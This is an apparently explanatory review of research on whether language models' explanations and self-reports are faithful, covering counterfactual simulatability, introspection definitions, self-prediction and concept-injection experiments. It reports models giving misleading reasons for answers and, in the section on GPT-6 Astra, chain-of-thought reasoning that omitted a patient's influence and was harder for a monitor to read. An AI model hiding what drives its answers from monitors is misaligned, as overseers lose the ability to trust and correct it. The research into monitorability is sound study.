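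Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed those concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They found that overlap in concepts didn't reliably show whether the concepts affected the answer. Their test can identify concepts that influence the answer, but a written explanation may still misstate how the model combined them.

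### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation of a model's answer helps someone predict its answers to altered versions of the question. Suppose a model classifies one patient as having heart disease and a second patient, who differs only in age, as not having it. Age must have affected the model's answers, so a faithful explanation of the first should have helped a reader predict the second.

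Mayne and colleagues measured it for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven datasets and covered health, income, employment and moral dilemmas, among other subjects. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as readers. Each saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

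gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if readers are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models don't always answer the same question the same way. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for readers of its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

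Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction, which the averages don't show. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been the whole reason, since it favours continuing in both cases.

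When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead readers if the changed question altered a person's education or occupation, but not if it altered their race, sex or age. So the misleading explanations weren't mainly concealing prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

### Why another study found no benefit

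Karvonen and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with behaviour that nobody had planted. They used a model to search other models' responses for surprising behaviour and run experiments to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistakes.

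A useful self-explanation would have let a reader predict the effect of renaming the parameters. Karvonen and colleagues gave five readers the original conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and asked whether particular edits would change the model's behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help the readers before the researchers trained the models to explain such behaviour. After this training, the explanations helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations had become specific and confident but were often wrong.

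The two studies are compatible. Mayne and colleagues mostly used tables that already listed the relevant facts, as the nine attributes were listed for the people choosing homes. Karvonen and colleagues ran the models without a chain of thought and looked for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, where a conventional explanation is especially likely to be wrong. A model's explanation of an ordinary decision may therefore be informative even if the same model can't explain its strangest mistakes, which are usually what an investigator wants to understand.

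An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without describing what drove them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations from other models that had given the same answer improved predictions almost as much as the model's own. A true explanation can also fail the test if it is irrelevant to the changed question. The test doesn't catch every false explanation either. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku says it carried the one, that correctly predicts it will answer 94 to 36 plus 58, but it didn't add 36 and 59 that way.

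### Astra's written reasoning

Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here a second model, can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it can see of the model's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test:

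- After researchers plant something such as a hint, can the monitor tell whether it influenced the answer?
- When a problem has only a few valid solutions, can the monitor identify the steps the model took?
- When researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, can the monitor predict it?

The score depends on both flagging answers that relied on a hint and clearing those that didn't, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score zero.

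When a monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed but did not close when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. In one test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning read as if it had reached those answers independently.

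Astra's final answers to those health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra was also easier to monitor overall when the monitor saw only its actions and final answers, not its reasoning. OpenAI warns that some of the difference came from monitoring errors on Sol's work, not real progress. The tests measure what one monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could infer, so a better monitor might have detected more. They also don't show that Astra's stated reasons caused its answers, since a monitor could correctly detect cheating from a suspicious remark in otherwise unfaithful reasoning.

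OpenAI attributes the decline partly to Astra having less need to write out its reasoning. That fits the finding that written reasoning is most faithful when a model depends on it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related worry about looped Transformers, networks that can pass their activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token. The safety experts it interviewed were more concerned about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further than about it making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

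## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanation of an answer helped readers predict a model's further answers almost as much as the model's own explanation did. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of what influenced them closely matched strangers' guesses. An explanation that an observer could have written may still be true, but asking the model for it then has no advantage over asking the observer.

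Researchers test for introspection by comparing a model with an observer. They disagree about what the observer may see and do, and so about which self-reports count as introspection.

### Three definitions

- Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, look for knowledge that a model could not have got from its training data. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not.
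- Comșa and Shanahan require a causal link. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process connects that state to the report.
- Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require an advantage. The model must learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use at equal or lower computational cost.

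Under the training-data definition, a model's correct statement that it is GPT-4o is probably not introspective, because its developers are likely to have put this in its training data or instructions. A model's statement that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers might be introspective, unless its training included many corrections of its multiplication. In that case, another model could draw the same conclusion from the corrections.

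The causal definition is undemanding, but it still excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They concluded that the description was most likely an imitation of how people talk about writing, with no relevant connection to how Gemini had produced the poem.

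Song and colleagues think the causal definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly reports that she has a fever. Her temperature caused her report through the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read it too. Comșa and Shanahan would more readily count her report as introspection, since their definition deliberately leaves out privileged access and allows self-interpretation to be a form of introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calls their definition "thin" and the one that requires an advantage over an observer "thicker".

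### A model guesses its own temperature

The three definitions give different verdicts on a model that tries to work out its own sampling temperature. This is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the software would pick the higher-scoring one 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79 per cent of the time at 1.5. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed the scores, so the model can detect the setting only through its effect on the tokens already picked.

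When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 for its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

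This meets the causal definition, because the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the model inferred its answer from that style. It fails the definition that requires an advantage, because anyone could read the sentence and draw the same conclusion.

Taken literally, the training-data definition has the awkward result that Gemini introspects when it judges its temperature from a sentence it has just written. Gemini's training data couldn't reveal the temperature, because users can change it with every request. A stronger model given the same question would write its own sentence and couldn't infer Gemini's setting from that. Gemini fails the definition only if the stronger model may also read Gemini's sentence. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by not letting models write anything before answering.

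Song and colleagues also tested whether models can do this task well. At 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, they prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

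In a follow-up, the models judged the temperature used to generate their own and each other's sentences, all written at 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above. They were no more accurate about themselves than about other models, and no better than chance at either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes this as a case in which an observer can infer the temperature too, but in this experiment neither the writer nor the observer could. About half of these reports therefore fail the causal definition as well, since it requires accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan presented their examples as an illustration, not as a measure of how often models get the temperature right.

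The definition that requires an advantage also has an odd consequence. Suppose a model can report some internal state that outsiders could otherwise find only with a probe that takes a lot of computation. If someone then invents a probe that takes very little, the model no longer counts as introspecting, though nothing about it has changed. The definition therefore doesn't describe what goes on inside a model well, though it is a sensible guide to when asking the model is worthwhile.

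### Predicting one's own answers

In the best-known early comparison between a model and an observer, Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of answers the models had not given. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the response it would produce if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have answered "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers could check the reply by separately asking the model to complete the phrase.

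At first the models did about as well as a program that always guessed the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o improved from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of request that it had not seen in this training. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

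| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. Too little data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent even with more examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

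Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training included no questions about what it would answer in hypothetical cases. On requests where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. So it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

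They suggest that the models were simulating themselves. On this account, a model first computes what it would say, such as "Fuji", and then finds the second letter of that word. They did not test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why some self-predictions failed. The models could not predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, all of which depend on long outputs that a model can't compute before writing its first token. Training on short answers also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

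The models also did not always have an advantage over the observer. In predicting whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a user asking "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o was correct 76.5 per cent of the time. A user would be more interested in this behaviour than in the second letter of a word.

The experiment also departs from the definition, which gives the observer all of the first model's training data, because GPT-4o saw only examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama completes the phrase with "Fuji" because of something in its original training text, GPT-4o had no chance to learn that. Llama's advantage might then come from being the model whose habits are in question, without any special ability to look inward. Relatedly, Singh and colleagues count self-simulation as privileged access but not as the model representing its own states. A model could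 compute "Fuji" and then "u" without representing "Fuji" as something it would say.

Self-simulation also does badly when judged by how much computation it takes. An outsider who wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer can give Llama the original request and look. That is more reliable than asking Llama for a prediction, and probably takes no more computation. Song and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, so they may not intend their definition to let the outsider run the model.

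### Nearly identical models

The ideal observer for this kind of test would be a near copy of the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own internal probabilities better than those of a near copy.

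The researchers measured that knowledge in two ways. Take the sentences "The boys near the car laugh" and "The boys near the car laughs". The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. A strong correlation between the two measures would suggest that the model's answers draw on the same knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

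Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about which pairs were difficult. On the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models matched each other's probabilities better than dissimilar ones did. After the researchers accounted for similarity, a model matched its own probabilities no better than it matched another model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

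Binder and colleagues had not controlled for similarity in this way, so their models' advantage might have been smaller against a more similar observer. But they also trained their models to predict themselves, while the models in the grammar study had no such training. And the question "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, not about the model. Byrne would say that people answer such questions by considering the sentences, without examining themselves. The grammar experiments therefore show that a model's opinions about grammar are a poor guide to its internal probabilities, but they are weaker evidence about what it could report if asked about those probabilities directly.

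### Weights that nobody stated

In Morris and colleagues' experiment, people reported how much nine attributes had influenced their choice between homes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models, but they had trained the preferences into the models, which ruled out some alternative explanations.

They fine-tuned models to choose between options on behalf of fictitious characters, each with randomly generated preferences. Suppose a character gives a hotel's noise a weight of −100 and its room size a weight of 40. If each attribute runs from 0 at the bottom of its range to 1 at the top, a hotel at 0.2 for noise and 0.3 for size scores −20 + 12 = −8. A hotel at 0.6 for noise and 0.9 for size scores −60 + 36 = −24, so the correct choice is the quieter, smaller hotel. The training data includes many pairs of hotels and the correct choice for each,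 but never the weights.

The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, and the models could report this accurately. Further training on such reports made the models more accurate, including about decisions the researchers had not taught them to make. Because the weights were random, a model could not have got them right by repeating what people usually want from a hotel.

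The definitions also disagree about this case, but in a different way. The training data doesn't state the weights, but a stronger model with access to the choices could infer them, so the reports don't meet the definition proposed by Binder and colleagues. An observer who sees only the question has no evidence of the weights, whereas an observer of the temperature task could read the sentence. Whether the reports meet the causal definition depends on what happens inside the model, which its answers alone can't establish.

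### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed up this experiment by examining the models' internals. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. They trained the open Qwen3 models to choose for 100 characters, with five attributes each. Instead of changing a model's original weights, they trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer. Here is how they measured success:

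- Decision performance is the correlation between the weights they intended to teach and the weights that best fit the model's choices.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights that best fit the model's choices and the weights it reports.

The model made its choices and its reports in separate conversations, so it could not infer the weights by looking back at its choices. It had not been trained on reports.

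The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could say how. These are the results for two copies saved at different points in its training:

| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become faithful. Those with 4 billion and 8 billion weights had negative faithfulness after training, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

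Before any of this training, all but the smallest model already described their preferences better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. If a model prefers quiet hotels and reports this because people generally prefer them, its report is faithful but not grounded. Training on random weights removed this source of agreement.

The early drop in faithfulness did not appear when the researchers let the model reason in writing before it reported, although they tried this on only one training run. The model may have used the extra text to imagine some choices and infer its weights from them, which would be a quite successful form of self-interpretation.

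### Preferences in earlier layers

To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive layers and tracked how its choices and reports deteriorated. In the later, faithful copy, the changes came five to six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words.

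The researchers tested the idea on a 14-billion-weight model that had learned to choose well but not to report faithfully. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only later layers did not help, and measured faithfulness was sometimes negative, so the improvement did not come from training fewer weights alone. This is the study's best evidence that the location of the preferences affects whether the model can report them, because the researchers controlled that location.

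In a partial replication with Google's Gemma 4 models, again strong faithfulness appeared only in the larger model and the faithful version depended on earlier layers. But there was no long delay between learning to choose and learning to report, so the delay may be specific to Qwen3 or to how it was trained.

### Whether choices and reports share a cause

A grounded report should depend on the same preferences that produce the choices. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues added a further small adapter to each of the two copies of the 32-billion-weight model, earlier and later, and trained both on the same new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported faithfully.

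They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the adapter contributes to an output. This gave two lists of scores for each model, one for making choices and one for reporting preferences. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

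In the faithful models, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. The unfaithful models' preferences seem to have formed too late in the network to reach their reports.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also switched on just the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

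This is good evidence that choices and reports shared more machinery in the faithful models, but weaker evidence that attribution similarity can identify a grounded report. All the faithful models were built on the later copy and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier copy, so anything else that changed between the two could have contributed to the difference. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the earlier copy alone. Those with higher attribution similarity tended to have more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

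The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a model's reports are false. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but don't come from the preferences behind its choices. If so, the score measures the right thing, even though it doesn't match faithfulness in that case. But one could explain away almost any failure of the measure in the same way, and the study has no independent way to check which models are grounded.

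### Stored knowledge and current states

The experiments with random weights show that a model's statements about itself can do more than repeat what its training text says about people or AI. Training on choices alone can teach a model about its own preferences, and the model can sometimes describe them when asked, even though nobody had put them into words.

This may still be quite limited self-knowledge. The instructions tell the model to imagine being a character, such as Prometheus choosing a hotel. The model could have learned that Prometheus hates noise in much the same way it might learn a fact about a character in a novel. Its report would then be about itself only in the sense that it uses the same information when it chooses for Prometheus.

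The reports also don't show that a model can observe a decision as it happens. The model is asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it hasn't made one in that conversation, so it can only report a standing preference. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues accept that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. If Binder and colleagues are right about self-simulation, it differs from both, because the model works out what it would do instead of recalling or observing it.

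The difference between knowing a general preference and knowing the reason for a particular decision matters when the decision is unusual. A woman who knows she dislikes noisy hotels could still be wrong about why she rejected one last night. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly says it generally favours experience could be wrong about why it produced a particular ranking.

Everything a model writes depends on its activations, so that dependence isn't enough to make a report self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that a model has to use its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call this introspection.

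A more direct test would change a preference for one decision only. A researcher could intervene on a model's activations to make it ignore noise while it chooses a hotel, then switch the intervention off and ask about the choice. A model relying on stored knowledge would report its usual weight for noise, while one with access to the decision should report that noise hardly mattered. The researcher would have to use options where the model picks the same hotel with or without the intervention, so that it couldn't infer the change from its choice. Researchers have not yet published this test on the trained preferences, but in related experiments they have added concepts to a model's activations and asked whether it notices.

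## Whether a model can detect and name its own internal states

A researcher can test whether a language model detects its own internal states by putting a thought into the model and seeing whether the model reports it. A person's report of a passing thought can't be checked this way, because there is no record of what she was thinking. Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method he calls concept injection.

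### How concept injection works

To inject the concept of bread, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. The result is a vector **v** that stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half the trials.
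4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question to the end of the reply, add **v** to the activations at that layer, at a chosen strength.
5. Compare the answers with those from control trials, where nothing is added.

The word "bread" does not appear in the new conversation, so an observer could not guess it from the question. If the model immediately answers that it detects a thought about bread, it can't have inferred this from its own earlier words either.

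Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did.
- Internality: this influence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

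Gemini's attempt to judge its temperature from a sentence about elephants would fail the internality criterion. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, explains why Lindsey asked whether the model detected a thought rather than what it was thinking about. A vector for "love" might push a model to finish the phrase "I am thinking about" with "love". That report would be true, but the model might not have registered its own state before producing the word. The vector has no obvious tendency to produce the word "yes", so answering the yes-or-no question seems to require a further step. Lindsey regards such an answer as only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

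### What the Claude models detected

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time with the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 control trials, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect anything. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

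For Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The model usually missed a weak injection, while a very strong one took over its answer. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Injections of intermediate strength produced stranger failures. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When he injected "amphitheaters" in a later layer, the model began to deny detecting a thought, wrote the word where it made no sense, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters, which it could have identified by reading its own reply.

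Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. He also invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it. The success rate was 18 per cent, about the same as before. But when he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing injection, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

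Lindsey stresses that models usually fail and that injection puts them in a state they would never meet in ordinary use. He also cannot verify the details that models add to their reports. After an injection of "algorithms", Opus 4.1 compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment supports the model's claim to have detected something about algorithms, but the rest of its description may be confabulation.

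### Claiming a word it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people explained choosing a photograph they had rejected. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using a word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said the word was an accident.

He then injected the vector for bread into the model's activations for the original sentence, before the false reply. The model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. So the model seems to judge whether it intended a word partly from its activations before the word appeared.

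The model based its claim of intention on an earlier internal state, even though Lindsey had planted that state, but it confabulated the reason it gave. This check also depended on a layer only slightly over halfway up the model, while detecting injected thoughts depended on a different layer, so a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

### Models that guess "apple"

Success in Lindsey's main test requires both detecting an injection and naming the concept. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald measured the two separately. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. These are the results in per cent, counting only coherent answers:

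| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, at the best layer | 53.9 | 31.7 |
| Correct naming, at the best layer | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8 | 21.3 |

Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to a concept, we would expect near misses, such as "ship" for "ocean". Even excluding guesses of "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

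Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something has happened but make up a story about what it was. On this reading, naming the injected concept is an abduction from the observation that something is unusual, and the candidate explanations are all the concepts someone might have injected. If the signal is equally probable whichever concept was injected, Bayes' rule leaves the priors unchanged, and the best guess is the concept that was most probable beforehand.

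A fixed preference for one word explains Qwen's default guess of "apple" fairly well, since Qwen answers "apple" with a probability of 97 per cent when told to name a word. It doesn't explain Llama's default guess, because Llama's most likely answer to that instruction is "Cloud". And when Qwen is given the injection question with nothing injected, "apple" has a negligible probability at every layer. The default guess must therefore depend on more than a fixed preference, and Lederman and Mahowald leave it partly unexplained.

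They attribute the correct answers to the injected vector, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept in any conversation. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that it no longer affected the reply directly, Qwen named the concept far less often. In another experiment, they made the model say the concept's name at the start of the conversation for no apparent reason. At the layer where this helped most, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest gain in detection was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent.

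However, the detection rates should be discounted somewhat, because Qwen also answered yes to other questions. With a strong injection at layer 30, it reported in 29 per cent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect, because at layer 30 and some other layers Qwen answered yes more often to the question about its own state than to any of the other questions.

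### When the concept can be recovered

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a good deal of information about an injected concept after the injection had stopped, more than one would expect if models detected only a bare signal. They injected concepts into a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed an opening exchange, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model could learn of the injection only from the activations it had stored for that exchange.

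They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes", in per cent:

| | Nothing injected | Concept injected |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Question with an explanatory document | 0.8 | 39.9 |

The document explained how a model's later computation can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this form of the question. A researcher who asked only the question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections.

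Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read its choice from a layer near the top of the network. With the prompt that worked best, it chose correctly almost every time for programming, 89 per cent of the time for death and 86 per cent for truth, but never for cats or bread. Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 if it had always been right.

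So the content isn't always lost. But choosing from nine concepts is much easier than naming one without a list, just as GPT-5.4 often recognized a diagnosis it had failed to propose. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that the injected concept may persist in the stored activations and influence the choice without the model recognizing it as injected. In fact, the choices were most informative under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

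Across all 24 prompts, better detection tended to go with better identification (a correlation of 0.68). There was no significant correlation in two larger models, and in one of these, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. The results therefore show that information about the concept can survive, but not that a model generally uses it to detect the injection.

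### The circuit behind a detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues looked inside a model to see how it detects an injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they studied Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, and broke its activations down into features, components that respond to recognizable patterns. They describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. By default, "gate" features in the later layers push the model to answer no.
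2. An injected vector activates "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection. Some of these are specific to a concept. Injecting "granite", for example, activates a feature that responds to geological terms.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which leaves the model free to answer yes.

To test this, the researchers injected concepts while holding 200 gate features at their levels without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the rate at which it could name the concept fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

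Detection and naming therefore seem to use largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued. Different concepts do activate different evidence carriers in the circuit, but much of this information is lost when the carriers act on a common set of gates, so the circuit can signal that a concept is present with little indication of which one.

This also limits the comparison with abduction. A model that inferred the concept from the detection signal alone could not be right 46 per cent of the time with 500 concepts, so when Gemma names the concept correctly, it must be getting the information from the vector by another route. The comparison works better for wrong guesses, where the model has reported a thought and must name something.

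Macar and colleagues also found evidence that a concept vector does more than push the model toward "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, then the reverse of that difference. In 23 per cent of pairs, both directions triggered a detection. If a vector only pushed the model toward "yes", reversing it should push the model toward "no".

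Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In a related experiment, OLMo, another open model, became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. But training may also have made models less likely to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the component of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

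### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model should not be able to pass by using cues in the input, and passing should require it to represent its own states as such. They applied the first condition to experiments in which models predicted labels taken from their own activations.

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could monitor its own activations. They used short descriptions of behaviour, some of them unethical, such as a woman telling her crying baby that she loves her, or that she hates her. They recorded the model's activations for each description, measured how far these pointed in a chosen direction, and used the results to divide the descriptions into two groups. The model then saw descriptions labelled by group and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did much better than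 chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

But the labels may also correspond to something in the text, such as whether the behaviour was ethical. Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe on the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. The probe predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. They also redefined the direction by training a probe on randomly shuffled ethical labels, so that the groups no longer matched any obvious property of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

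They found the same problem in work by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations favoured the true answer and how strongly they favoured the false one. Probes given only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. For example, Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the level for the true answer 48 per cent of the time, while a probe given only the subject and the false answer was right 57 per cent of the time.

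These experiments provide no evidence that a model consults its activations, because anyone with the text could do equally well. The model could still be consulting them, since reading the text and consulting activations can lead to the same answer.

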